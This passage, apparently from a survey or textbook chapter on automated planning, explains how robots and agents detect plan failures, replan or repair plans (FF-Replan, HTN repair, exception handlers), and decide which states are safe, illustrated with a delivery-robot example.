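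The same kind of count can help the delivery robot tell a skid from a locked door between S and M. Suppose its policy is to return from L and try again, and someone locks the door on one trip in a hundred. Two skids in a row are about equally rare, so after two failures the door is about as likely to be locked as not. After a third, the probability that it is locked rises to about 91 percent, but waiting for that failure raises the cost so far from 5 to 8. The threshold for concluding that the door is locked is therefore a tradeoff between false alarms and time spent repeating an action that cannot succeed.

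Robots that plan with learned models can also check for unfamiliar situations before acting. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), a neural network predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action. A second network, trained on the same data, tries to reconstruct each predicted image. A large reconstruction error suggests that the prediction is unlike anything in the training data, so the planner penalizes that action. This improved an existing system, DINO-WM. However, how unfamiliar a situation looks doesn't determine whether it matters to the task. A dark corridor may look unlike any training image but make no difference to the delivery, and when a wheel jams, the camera may still show exactly what it usually shows at M.

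Software agents built on language models usually have no explicit list of conditions to check. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies such agents using the command line in software environments that have changed. Earlier research split adaptation into detecting a change, diagnosing its cause and updating the agent's knowledge or behaviour, often with a separate component for each. A language-model agent's assumptions are mostly implicit in its record of past commands and results, so a monitor would first have to infer those assumptions.

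## Generating a way back from an uncovered state

Suppose a porter has left the delivery robot in the loading bay, K, and the robot has detected that it is there. Its policy has no entry for K, so it needs a recovery instruction. A system can produce this instruction in four ways.

| Method | What it needs | When it is preferable |
|---|---|---|
| plan afresh from the current state to the goal | a model that describes the current state, and time to plan | the change is large, or nobody depends on the old plan |
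| plan a short route back to a state that the old policy covers | the same, plus a record of the covered states | the machine is near its old course, or the old policy was expensive to build and check |
| repair the old plan | a record of how the planner arrived at it | a small change affects part of a long plan, or other agents rely on the plan |
| call a handler prepared for this kind of exception | a handler written in advance, and a way to recognise the exception | the exception is common, urgent or missing from the main model |

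Only a handler can deal with a jammed wheel, because the other methods plan with the main model, which has no variable for the wheels.

### Planning afresh with FF-Replan

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the best-known replanning program. The program uses the classical planner FF and keeps a table of states and actions that starts empty.

1. Before the run, turn the probabilistic model into a determinization, in which every action has a single, certain outcome.
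2. Look up the current state in the table. If it has an action, carry it out, observe the new state and repeat this step.
3. If it has none, call FF to find a plan from the current state to the goal. Follow the plan through the deterministic model and store each state on the way with its action. Then go back to step 2.
4. Stop at the goal.

The table is a policy that grows during the run, and every uncovered state triggers another call to FF. For the delivery robot, the first call at S returns "go, go", which adds entries for S and M to the table. If the robot slips into L, it finds no entry there and calls FF again.

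Yoon and colleagues tried two determinizations. One keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, and the other, like PR2's, turns every outcome into a separate action that FF can use in its plan. The version of FF-Replan that won the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition used the first. Each entrant had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times, with a server simulating the results of its actions. Most of the other entrants were MDP solvers, which reason about the probabilities directly. They often failed on large problems, while FF could plan for these in seconds. On the largest problem in Boxworld, where lorries sometimes drive to the wrong city, FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials. The only other entrants that ever succeeded on it used advice written by people.

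FF-Replan did badly on a few other problems from the same competition, and the choice of determinization made a large difference to some of them.

| Problem | Difficulty | Successes in 30, most likely outcome | Successes in 30, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| air travel | every action needs a final step that rarely succeeds | 0 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | moving two discs at once is quicker but may lead to a dead end | 0 | 11 |
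| exploding blocks | putting down a block may destroy what is underneath | 3 | 5 |
| two routes with flat tyres | only one route has spare tyres | 7 | 7 |

In the air travel problem, the most likely result of the final step is that nothing happens. A model that keeps only this result has no path to the goal, so FF never finds a plan. Including all outcomes solves this, but it doesn't make FF choose the route with spare tyres. Another entrant solved that problem in all 30 trials.

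Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the 135 problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered. It succeeded more often than the official winner, FPG, in eight of the nine domains. Its average success rate across the domains was about 77 percent, compared with about 54 percent for FPG. However, its routes could be long. In the blocks domain, its successful trials averaged 73 actions, while a planner called FOALP solved every problem with an average of 37.

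Yoon and colleagues called their program a baseline and hoped that others would soon beat it. They thought its success showed that most of the competition problems did not test planners on what makes uncertainty difficult, not that replanning was the right way to handle uncertainty. For example, the exploding blocks in the 2006 competition were much less likely to matter than those in 2004.

### Why the replanner takes the shortcut

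The delivery robot's map has the feature that most of those problems lacked. When the robot is in L, the determinization offers it three routes:

| Route from L | Cost in the determinization | Real chance of falling into the pit |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 2 | 0.1 |
| detour, go | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |
| return, go, go | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 0, if the robot takes the detour after any further slip |

The planner picks the shortcut, and one time in ten the robot falls into the pit. FF-Replan then calls FF from P, which finds no plan, so the robot stops for good. Both determinizations lead to this mistake. The one that keeps only the most likely outcomes leaves out the fall, while the one that keeps all outcomes includes "shortcut to P" as a separate action, but that action doesn't help FF reach the goal. At S, this second model even contains a plan that relies on the slip, "go to L, shortcut to G", which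 costs 4, the same as going through M.

The fall is the one outcome that replanning can't put right, and it is also the one that the determinization leaves out of account.

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to characterise the problems on which replanners do worse than planners that use the probabilities. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". An informal summary of their paper, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, gives three conditions:

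- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- Where two paths diverge, the agent's choice of action affects which one it follows.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, two actions both have a chance of success, and one is more likely than the other to lead to the dead end.

The delivery robot's map meets all three conditions. Paths to G run through M and through L, and the robot's choice at L determines whether it goes by way of M. The shortcut and the detour can both succeed, but only the shortcut can end in the pit. If builders closed the detour and the return, the pit would remain, but the problem would no longer be interesting in this sense, because the shortcut would be the only way out of L and a planner given the probabilities would take it too. The 2004 blocks problems fail the third condition because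 a dropped block can always be picked up again.

In Little and Thiébaux's simplest example, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The climber can call for help, which is sure to come, or climb down alone with a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. A model with only the most likely outcomes makes climbing look safe. A model that includes all outcomes at equal cost makes climbing the shortest plan. The climber waits for help only if the cost of each outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the single sequence of events most likely to happen.

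Logarithmic costs would also lead the delivery robot to take the detour. The detour and the "go" that follows are both certain, so their total cost is 0, while the shortcut costs −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. But the safest action doesn't always include the most likely single run. Suppose two people are equally likely to bring the climber's ladder, and the model lists them as separate outcomes. Calling for help never fails, but each run that begins with it now has a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.6 for climbing down, so the planner again selects climbing down.

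### Making the replanner less optimistic

Including different outcomes in the replanner's model can help. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) used triangle tireworld, the flat-tyre problem designed by Little and Thiébaux. They gave a replanner two versions of the model, one where no tyre goes flat and one where every tyre does, and ran each version 50 times on each of ten maps. With the optimistic version, the replanner reached the goal 30, 10 and 4 times on the three smallest maps and never on the others. With the pessimistic version, it succeeded in every run on nine maps and in 28 runs on the largest, where it ran out of time.

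Pineda and Zilberstein warn, however, that assuming the worst would work poorly in their other test problem, a car race in which the car sometimes slips. On three tracks of increasing size, even the best single-outcome model raised the expected cost 9, 28 and 49 percent above the optimum. A model with two outcomes per action kept the increase between 5 and 12 percent. The all-outcomes model more than doubled the cost. In that model, a plan can avoid accelerating altogether and rely on unlikely slips to move the car in whatever direction is needed.

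Their own proposal resembles the fault counter that Jensen and colleagues used, but keeps the probabilities. The planner treats some outcomes as normal and the rest as exceptions, and plans for at most k exceptions. If a robot in L plans with k = 1, its model includes the fall into P, so it will take the detour if the model penalizes the fall heavily enough. After k exceptions, the machine needs a new plan. The planner computes it while the machine carries out its next action, and prepares for every state in which that action could end. If planning takes no longer than the action, the machine never has to stop and wait.

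Yoon and colleagues suggested two ways to use the probabilities while keeping FF. In one, hindsight optimization, the program randomly draws the outcomes of all future actions, runs FF with those outcomes known in advance, and records the first action of the plan. It repeats this many times and chooses the action recorded most often. They expected this to be more robust where chance matters. It would still fail in L, because the shortcut works in nine out of ten draws and is the shortest route in all of these, so its first action would be recorded most often.

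The other suggestion, policy rollout, would do better. The program simulates each available action, lets FF-Replan continue from the result, and averages the outcomes over many simulated runs. The pit then counts against the shortcut in proportion to its probability, unless none of the simulated runs ends in the pit, which has a 35 percent chance of happening with ten runs. A prototype improved on FF-Replan by a significant margin in the exploding blocks domain.

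These changes make dead ends less likely but don't rule them out. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz notes that even state-of-the-art replanners can't guarantee reaching the goal, and is developing a planner called CoGNeRe to address this. A machine that replans therefore needs a separate check on where its new plan could lead.

### Returning to a covered state

A machine doesn't have to plan all the way to the goal if it can get back to a state for which it already has instructions. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) calls this "back-on-track" repair. The planner looks for the shortest plan that reaches any state the old plan would have passed through. The machine follows this new plan and then the rest of the old one. PR2 and RFF apply the same idea while they are still building the policy. PR2 tries to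 "plan locally", and RFF has the option of aiming for covered states.

For a robot in K, the targets are S, M, L and G, and it can reach S or M in one action. Driving to S has a cost of 3 and driving to M has a cost of 4, so the lowest-cost return goes to S. But M is nearer to the goal, so returning to S does not necessarily minimize the total cost of the trip.

The main advantage of returning is that the old policy's guarantees apply again. The policy with the detour is strong from both S and M, and a checking program may already have confirmed this. Once the robot has driven to either place, it will certainly deliver the parcel within three more actions, as long as the model holds. A new plan from FF-Replan would not guarantee this. The route back must also be checked, because each of its actions could go wrong, but checking it takes far less work than checking a whole policy. From K the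 check is trivial, since both drives have only one outcome.

The targets should be the conditions that the remaining steps need, rather than complete states. If the model records whether the corridor lamp works, and the lamp burns out while the robot is in K, the robot may never return to a complete state from its old plan, but it can still reach "at M, parcel on board". Adding the goal to the targets ensures that the planner finds a plan whenever planning from scratch would.

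### Updating the old search

Repair goes further than returning because it can change any part of the old plan and reuse the work that went into it. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) describes a method that keeps the planner's whole search tree and updates it when something changes. The method is intended for machines whose surroundings change while they are still planning, such as a football robot that gets new sensor readings ten times a second. A plan that begins by turning with the ball may fail if the ball rolls 10 cm away, but it still works if the ball rolls closer, and in that case the robot should continue planning as before.

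Their planner is a version of A\*. It keeps a list of unfinished action sequences and extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. For each sequence, it also stores three formulas: the condition for the last action to be possible, the cost of that action, and the estimate of the remaining cost. As in their execution monitor, regression expresses all three in terms of the current state.

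When facts change, the recovery algorithm uses an index to find the formulas that mention them, and evaluates only those.

1. If an action has become impossible, remove every sequence that begins with the steps up to and including that action.
2. If an action has become possible, add the sequence that ends with it.
3. If the cost of an action has changed, add the difference to every sequence that contains it at that point.
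4. Correct any estimates that have changed, sort the list and resume the search.

Suppose the robot in K has just chosen "drive to M, go" when a shutter closes across the road to M. The algorithm deletes that sequence and resumes from "drive to S", which was already on the list.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that resuming the search after an update gives the same plan as starting again in the new state, or shows in both cases that there is none. They show that the updated list contains all the possible sequences and no impossible ones, with the right costs and estimates. The update may involve any facts that the model describes, and nobody has to list the possible changes beforehand. The guarantee requires that the estimates never exceed the true remaining cost, as is usual for A\*, and it depends on the accuracy of the model that both searches share. Because Fritz and McIlraith treat every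 action as having a single outcome, their algorithm would return the same shortcut in L as FF-Replan, but sooner.

The researchers solved a purchasing problem, changed one number in the model by up to 50 percent, and timed recovery against planning from scratch. Recovery was on average 33.64 times faster if the updated list already had a finished plan at the top, and 10.56 times faster if the search had to continue. An earlier version of the paper, *Planning in The Face of Frequent Exogenous Events*, gives an overall average of 24.11 times faster. The gain was smaller in an air travel problem, where recovery took 0.14 seconds on average and replanning took 0.51. With a less accurate estimate of the remaining cost, recovery slowed to 0.35 seconds and replanning to 1.07.

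Fritz and McIlraith consider these averages less important than whether recovery gets faster as the change gets smaller. Suppose planning takes 10 seconds and the world changes in the meantime. If dealing with those changes takes 8 seconds, fewer new changes occur during that time, and dealing with them might take 6. Eventually the planner catches up and has a plan that is optimal when the machine starts to act. Planning from scratch takes about as long after a small change as after a large one, so it may never catch up.

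They tested this by repeatedly changing a random number during planning, with a time limit of 30 times the normal planning time. In the smallest travel problem, with changes of up to 40 percent arriving five times per normal planning period, the planner caught up in every run if it updated the tree after each change. If it finished planning before handling any changes, it caught up in 43 percent of runs. At ten changes per period, the success rates were 93 and 6 percent. In the second travel problem, which was much harder, even updating after each change succeeded in at most 20 percent of runs at that rate.

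All of these experiments altered quantities such as prices or distances. Carrying a robot from S to K instead makes the first action of every stored sequence impossible, so the algorithm has to discard the old list and build a new one. The result would still be correct, but the algorithm could reuse little of its earlier work. A search tree is most useful when the machine stays roughly where it was and something else has changed.

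### Repairing hierarchical plans

Many practical planners use hierarchical task networks (HTNs). People supply methods, which are recipes for breaking a task into smaller tasks, and the planner applies them until only actions are left. "Deliver the parcel" might become "collect the parcel", "carry it to G" and "hand it over". This produces a tree with the whole task at the top and the actions at the bottom, and a repair program can replace one branch without changing the others.

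Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) found in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* that three recent programs use different definitions of a repair. The paper sorts the situations a program may face into four overlapping classes.

| Class | Situation | Program whose repairs fit the definition |
|---|---|---|
| normal execution | the observed state is the predicted one | none needed |
| anomaly | the observed state differs from the prediction | REWRITE |
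| predicted task failure | in addition, a condition of a remaining action, or of a method above it in the tree, will not hold | SHOPFIXER |
| predicted action failure | in addition, a condition of a remaining action itself will not hold | IPYHOPPER |

REWRITE turns the repair into a new planning problem in which the last action's unexpected result is defined as its normal effect. The new plan must begin with exactly the actions the machine has already carried out, and the methods must be able to produce the whole sequence. SHOPFIXER records which steps supply the conditions for later ones. After a disturbance, it uses these links to find the first step that will fail, and rebuilds the smallest part of the tree it can. IPYHOPPER, which keeps no such record, replans the failed task from the current state, simulates the rest of the plan, and repairs the next failure it finds. It moves to a larger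 task only when every method for the smaller one has failed.

The difference between SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER matters when methods have conditions that their actions lack. Suppose a method for crossing a yard is allowed only when no lorries are about, but the individual driving actions have no such condition. If a lorry arrives before the robot sets out, SHOPFIXER detects a failure and looks for another method. IPYHOPPER checks only whether each action is possible, so it lets the robot cross. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPYHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can, but its additional repairs break methods' conditions in this way, so they aren't always desirable.

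REWRITE can produce some repairs that the other two programs can't, but it misses some that they can produce. Suppose a robot has collected a parcel and then finds the corridor blocked, and the method for going by lift also begins with collecting the parcel. REWRITE can count the earlier collection as the first step of the lift method. The other programs start the lift method from the beginning, and fail if the robot can't collect a parcel it already has. But REWRITE can't repeat a step unless some method allows it. In one test problem, a satellite's instrument loses its calibration just before an observation. The obvious repair is to calibrate it again, but the methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so REWRITE reports that no repair exists.

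Zaidins and colleagues ran the programs on 70 problems from three domains. They ran each problem 50 times, with one random disturbance per run and a limit of 300 seconds.

| Domain | SHOPFIXER | IPYHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellites | solved all | solved all | solved 60 to 85 percent, depending on the problem |
| planetary rovers | 35 failures, 3 from lack of time | 97 failures, 78 from lack of time | 99 failures, 2 from lack of time |
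| factory orders | solved all | ran out of time on some of the larger problems | solved all |

IPYHOPPER was usually the fastest on easy problems because it does nothing until a disturbance occurs. SHOPFIXER took time to build its records, but they helped on harder problems. On the last rover problem, it succeeded in every run, while IPYHOPPER succeeded in 36 percent. REWRITE was generally the slowest because it recomputes the whole plan, including the part already carried out. Zaidins and colleagues give REWRITE's times little weight because its inventors had aimed to define it clearly and had not yet tried to make it fast.

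REWRITE's failures also result mostly from how it defines a repair, since it almost always had time to prove that no repair of that kind existed. This strictness is a drawback if the methods are only a convenient way to generate plans, and SHOPFIXER is then the better choice. But if the methods encode a procedure that has to be valid throughout, as in a laboratory or a hospital, a program that inserts a second attempt may produce a sequence that the procedure forbids.

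The disturbances were also somewhat artificial. In the factory domain, most of them would have made the goal unreachable, so the researchers added an action that resets an order. They note that people rarely write planning models with recovery in mind. An action that undoes a mistake may be missing from the model because the original plan never needed it, and then no repair program can find it.

### Keeping the plan or starting again

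A new plan is stable if it resembles the old one. Komenda and colleagues measure this by counting the steps at which some agent's action has changed. Stability is valuable when other people or machines depend on the plan. If the delivery robot changes its route, a colleague waiting at M with a second parcel needs to know. Operators also have less to check if most of the plan is familiar. Zaidins and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Fox and colleagues in which repair produced new plans faster than replanning did, and with fewer changes.

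Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to save time. Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is as hard as planning from scratch. A failed repair also delays the new plan the machine then needs. Fritz and McIlraith argue that the worst case is a poor guide to small, frequent changes, and their measurements support this for the changes they tested.

Komenda and colleagues tested when repair is worthwhile for teams whose members plan together by exchanging messages. Underwater vehicles, for example, can carry fast computers but have to communicate by sound, so communication limits them more than computation does. The researchers tested back-on-track repair and a "lazy" method, in which the team carries out whatever remains possible of the old plan, skips the rest, and plans for what is missing only at the end. If a robot with three parcels to hand over finds the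 second one gone, it hands over the first and third before planning what to do about the second.

In a delivery problem where three agents had to coordinate often and actions sometimes failed, both methods did well.

| Average relative to replanning | Back-on-track repair | Lazy repair |
|---|---|---|
| messages | 59% | 43% |
| planning time | 54% | 51% |
| actions carried out | 96% | 81% |

Repair's advantage over replanning shrank when the agents rarely had to coordinate, and for satellites that never had to coordinate, repair needed more messages than replanning. The advantage also disappeared in the original delivery problem when the researchers changed a random fact about the world instead of making an action fail. Such a change may put a lorry in another city, further from the original plan than a failed action would leave the team. The planner could handle only small problems, with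 at most two points of coordination, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger teams.

Lazy repair is also risky because skipping a failed step and carrying on is safe only if no later step does harm without it. If the skipped step was fitting a spare tyre, the rest of the plan may take the car somewhere it can't return from. Komenda and colleagues therefore advise caution with this method where actions are irreversible.

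Starting again also makes sense when the change is an improvement. If the porter had carried the robot to a door next to G, the shortest way back to the old plan might lead away from the goal. A program designed for stability could keep a detour the robot no longer needs.

### Handlers for expected kinds of exception

A handler is a small controller that people or a planner prepare in advance for one kind of trouble. It can have its own model, with variables that the main model lacks. A wheel handler for the delivery robot could distinguish a jammed wheel from a free one, and try reversing before it calls for help. The robot still has to choose which handler to run, often before it has identified the problem.

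In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues give this decision to a supervising process. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible exception and for normal operation. A policy maps each belief to the process that should run next. If normal operation is likely enough, the supervisor runs the regular controller for a fixed period. If a particular exception is likely, it runs the handler for that exception until the handler finishes. If the belief is too uncertain, the supervisor can first gather information, for instance by waiting. Every process returns a signal when it ends, such as "success" or "still blocked", which the supervisor uses to update its belief.

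Suppose something is blocking the delivery robot's corridor and is equally likely to be a person or a crate. In each ten-second interval, a person moves away with probability 0.8, and a crate never does. If the corridor is still blocked after ten seconds, the probability of a crate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. After another ten seconds it is about 96 percent, and the robot should stop waiting and run the handler for driving round a fixed obstacle.

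Formally, the supervisor solves a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the MDP for machines that can't observe their state directly. Large problems of this kind are very hard to solve, so the supervisor uses only a summary of each handler: how it is likely to change the situation, whether it is likely to clear the exception, its cost, and which signals it returns. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that without this separation, a route with 30 junctions and three kinds of obstacle, each with its own 40-state model, would have 30 × 40³, or nearly two million, combined states.

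The method was applied to a self-driving car. The regular controller chose the route and assumed the road was clear. Separate handlers dealt with static obstacles such as parked cars, dynamic ones that stop and go, such as dustcarts, and erratic ones such as animals. All three used the same model with different probabilities that the obstacle would move. As a result, the car passed a static obstacle at once, passed a dynamic one cautiously, and waited for an erratic one. If none of the handlers suited the obstacle, the car handed control to its driver.

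In simulation, the car followed a route with three obstacles of each kind and three that it couldn't recognise.

| Handlers available | Collisions or endless waits | Time driven autonomously | Handovers to the driver | Journey time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | – | – | – |
| driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
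| driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Each new handler saved three handovers and about 50 seconds. The driver alone was enough to prevent every incident, so the experiment measures how far handlers can reduce the need for a person, not how much safer they make the car. Svegliato and colleagues also drove a real prototype past a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian, but give no measurements for these tests.

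They argue that each obstacle handler is certain to succeed because the car can always stop and wait until the obstacle is out of its way. This relies on a fairness assumption, as strong cyclic plans do. If an abandoned lorry blocks the road, the car will wait behind it forever unless the supervisor stops the handler and calls the driver.

The supervisor also assumes that only one exception occurs at a time, and the researchers leave combinations to future work. Ten kinds of exception make 45 pairs, and two handlers that each work well on their own may conflict when both are triggered. For example, a robot facing a crate shouldn't start driving round it if one of its wheels is jammed. A designer can send such cases to a person, as the car does with obstacles it can't recognise, but this works only if someone is available to respond.

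## Ruling out unsafe recoveries and stopping when none is left

A planner searching for a way out of the side lane, L, can find the shortcut, the detour or the return. The shortcut may end in the pit, so the robot should discard it before comparing the costs of the other two. A planner that checks only whether an action can lead to the goal will keep the shortcut, because it usually reaches the goal.

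### Reaching the goal and avoiding failure

Suppose the modeller decides that the delivery robot fails only if it falls into the pit, P. The robot pulls into a parking bay and the gate locks behind it. The bay is a dead end because the robot can no longer deliver the parcel, but it is safe because the robot can stay there indefinitely without falling into P.

On another trip, the robot slips into L after builders have closed both the detour and the return. It can't stay there because lorries use the lane. The shortcut still leads to G nine times in ten, so L is not a dead end. But L is unsafe, because nothing the robot can do is certain to keep it out of the pit.

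Planners that build complete policies don't usually distinguish these cases. PR2 forbids any state-action pair that might lead to a dead end, whether that is the parking bay or the pit. This makes sense while the planner is trying to guarantee delivery, but once it can't, the robot has to distinguish the acceptable dead end, the bay, from the pit.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, look only at whether a machine can avoid failure. A safe policy, in their sense, doesn't have to reach a goal. It may stop where the model allows it, or loop forever. This makes the fairness assumption unnecessary. If someone has locked the door between S and M, a robot that alternates between "go" and "return" is safe because it never falls into the pit, even though it never delivers its parcel. A flat battery makes this policy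 unsafe only if the modeller has listed it as a failure.

### The safety value

The safety value V(s) is 0 if state s is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. Every failure state has the value 1. For any other state,

V(s) = min over actions a of max over outcomes s′ in γ(s, a) of V(s′).

The maximum gives an action the value of its worst possible outcome, and the minimum corresponds to the machine choosing its best action. An action therefore has value 0 only if all its outcomes are safe, and a state is safe if it has at least one such action.

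To compute the values, a program sets V to 1 for the failure states and 0 for all others, then applies the formula to every state until nothing changes. The robot can stop at G, which the model represents as an action, "wait", that leads from G back to G. For this state the formula gives only V(G) = V(G), which is true whether V(G) is 0 or 1, so the result depends on the starting value. Starting from 0 means that a state counts as safe unless the formula raises its value.

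Here are the results for three versions of the robot's map, leaving out the loading bay.

| State | Original map | Detour and return closed | Detour and return closed, robot can wait at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the original map, the shortcut has the value max(0, 1) = 1, but the detour and the return both have the value 0, so L is safe. With those two closed, only the shortcut is left and V(L) becomes 1. The program then returns to S, where the only action, "go", may lead to M or L and so has the value max(0, 1) = 1. S is therefore unsafe too, although the robot would have to slip twice to end up in the pit. On the third map, "wait" has the value 0, so S is safe again, but the robot can guarantee its safety there only by not setting out.

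A machine can use these values to filter its recoveries. In a safe state, it discards every action with the value 1. At least one action remains, and the remaining actions lead only to safe states, where the machine can apply the filter again. If the model is right and the machine never takes a discarded action, it never fails. The filter does not ensure progress, however. On the third map, the only action it leaves the robot at S is waiting.

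The safety value also ignores probabilities. On the second map, a robot that sets out from S and takes the shortcut after a slip has a 1 percent chance of falling into the pit, but S gets the same value as the pit. If a modeller listed every conceivable accident, nearly every state would have the value 1 and the filter would discard everything. The filter works best where some actions can't lead to failure, or where the modeller has decided which outcomes are too unlikely to include. Elsewhere, the planner has to weigh the risks, for example by assigning a large penalty to failure.

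### Three algorithms for deciding whether a state is safe

Computing V for every state is impractical in a large model. Schmalz and Jain compare algorithms that decide whether a single state is safe, ideally without examining most of the others.

Their algorithm Prop-U works backwards from failure. It keeps a set of states known to be unsafe, which at first contains only the failure states. It marks every action with an outcome in the set, adds any state whose actions are all marked, and repeats until there are no more actions to mark. On the third map, it starts with P, marks the shortcut, adds L and marks "go" at S. It then stops without adding S, because "wait" at S is unmarked. The backward search for strong plans also builds up a set of states, but it adds a state when at least one action has all its outcomes in the set, rather than when every action has at least one outcome in it.

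Prop-U adapts a method for reachability games, in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. In Prop-U, the machine chooses the actions and an imaginary opponent chooses their outcomes. The running time is at worst proportional to the total number of outcomes of all actions in all states, and Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case.

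In practice, Prop-U fails because there are too many failure states. If a model has 80 variables and failure depends on two of them, every combination of values for the other 78 gives another failure state. On the test problems, Prop-U ran out of memory while still listing these states. Binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets compactly, could hold the initial set but became too large after a few backward steps.

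TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches forwards from the state in question, trying an action, then an action in each resulting state, and so on. It turns back when it reaches a failure state or a state it has already evaluated, or when an action leads only to states on its current path, because the machine would be going round in a loop. If every action in a state can lead to an unsafe state, TarjanSafe marks that state as unsafe. When it has explored a whole group of states that all lead to one another and found none of them unsafe, it marks the state where it entered the group as safe. It is named after Tarjan's algorithm, which finds such groups.

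TarjanSafe can finish very quickly if it tries the right actions first. If it starts from L on the original map and tries the detour first, it needs to examine only L, M and G. But Schmalz and Jain found a type of problem on which it is extremely slow. In this type of problem, an action in the first state leads to either of two states. From each of these, an action leads to either of two more, and this continues for d layers until all the paths meet in a last state that leads back to the first.

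All the states in this model are safe, but they belong to one loop, so TarjanSafe can't mark any of them as safe until it has finished exploring the first. Until then, it explores a state again every time it reaches it by a different path. Going from five layers to 30 increases the number of states only from 12 to 62, but the number of paths grows from 32 to more than a billion.

The third approach, policy iteration, starts with a complete policy and corrects it. The basic version repeats three steps:

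1. Find all the states that the policy can reach, and update V for each of them.
2. If none of them is unsafe, report that the start is safe. If the start itself now has the value 1, report that it is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, build a new policy that picks an action with the lowest value in each state, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the first policy for the delivery robot takes the shortcut at L. The first pass finds P among the reachable states, so this policy is not safe. L keeps the value 0 because it has two safer actions, and the new policy uses one of them. The second pass finds no unsafe states, so the algorithm stops.

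After the first pass, every policy avoids actions already known to be unsafe wherever it can. If such a policy still leads from a state with value 0 to one with value 1, the state with value 0 had no better action, so its value must change to 1. Each further failed pass therefore shows that at least one more state is unsafe, so the number of passes can't grow faster than the number of states.

Schmalz and Jain's improved version, iPI, builds and checks the policy at the same time. It drops an action as soon as it finds an unsafe outcome, and it tries the actions in a fixed order to avoid calculating which has the lowest value. The algorithm may provisionally accept a state because it leads back to another that is still being examined, and then find that the other state is unsafe, so it walks through the policy again using its earlier results.

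In the table below, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions counted separately for each state, and b is the largest number of outcomes any action has. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Best-case running time grows with | Worst-case running time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of failure states | b × m |
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy | at least 2ᵐ |
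| iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy | at most b × m × n |

A planner for complete policies could also determine whether a safe policy exists if the model were changed first. Schmalz and Jain add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action outside the failure states, and make the failure states impossible to leave. A policy that avoids failure then has a chance of reaching the artificial goal at every step, so under fairness it will eventually reach it. A policy that might enter a failure state might be trapped there and never reach the goal. The original problem therefore has a safe policy exactly when the new one has a strong cyclic plan, which PR2 could look for. Schmalz and Jain did not test this, partly because their problems and PR2's use different modelling languages.

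### Results on the test problems

Schmalz and Jain tested iPI and TarjanSafe on states that learned policies, all small neural networks, could reach. The problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages, following a car and balancing a pendulum. Some had as many as 80 whole-number variables. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory.

The two algorithms performed about equally well on these problems, and iPI decided almost every case within a second. Many of the safe states were near a short loop in which the machine could remain safe forever, so neither algorithm had to search far. For the unsafe states, both soon traced the danger back to the start.

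The researchers also created a problem based on the video game *Flappy Bird*. A bird moves up or down, and each move may also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy must avoid the obstacles forever. As in the layered example, many paths lead to the same states, and all of them belong to one large loop. On safe states, iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe grew exponentially. On unsafe states, the two did not differ significantly, because TarjanSafe could prove that the start was unsafe without trying every path.

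The *Flappy Bird* result shows that TarjanSafe's weakness can appear in a recognisable control task, but not how common such problems are, because Schmalz and Jain designed the task to expose that weakness. Since iPI was never significantly slower, there is little reason to risk TarjanSafe's worst case.

They also tried three orders for iPI's actions: the order in the model, a random order, and the learned policy's ranking. All three led to safe policies quickly. The order in the model was fastest because it took no time to compute.

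### Finding and repairing faults

These algorithms can help find where a learned policy goes wrong. Here a "fault" is the policy's choice, in a safe state, of an action that might lead to an unsafe state, whereas in fault-tolerant planning it was a failed action. Jain and colleagues' testing method looks for runs in which the policy reaches a failure state. It then checks whether each state along the run was safe, to find where the policy lost its last guarantee of avoiding failure.

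That point may come well before the failure. Suppose a learned policy uses "go" at S and M and the shortcut at L, and a test run goes from S to L and then into the pit. On the original map, the fault is the shortcut, because L was safe and the robot could have taken the detour. On the map where the detour and the return are closed, L was already unsafe when the robot arrived. If the robot could have waited at S, the fault is "go" at S, when the robot was still two actions away from the fall.

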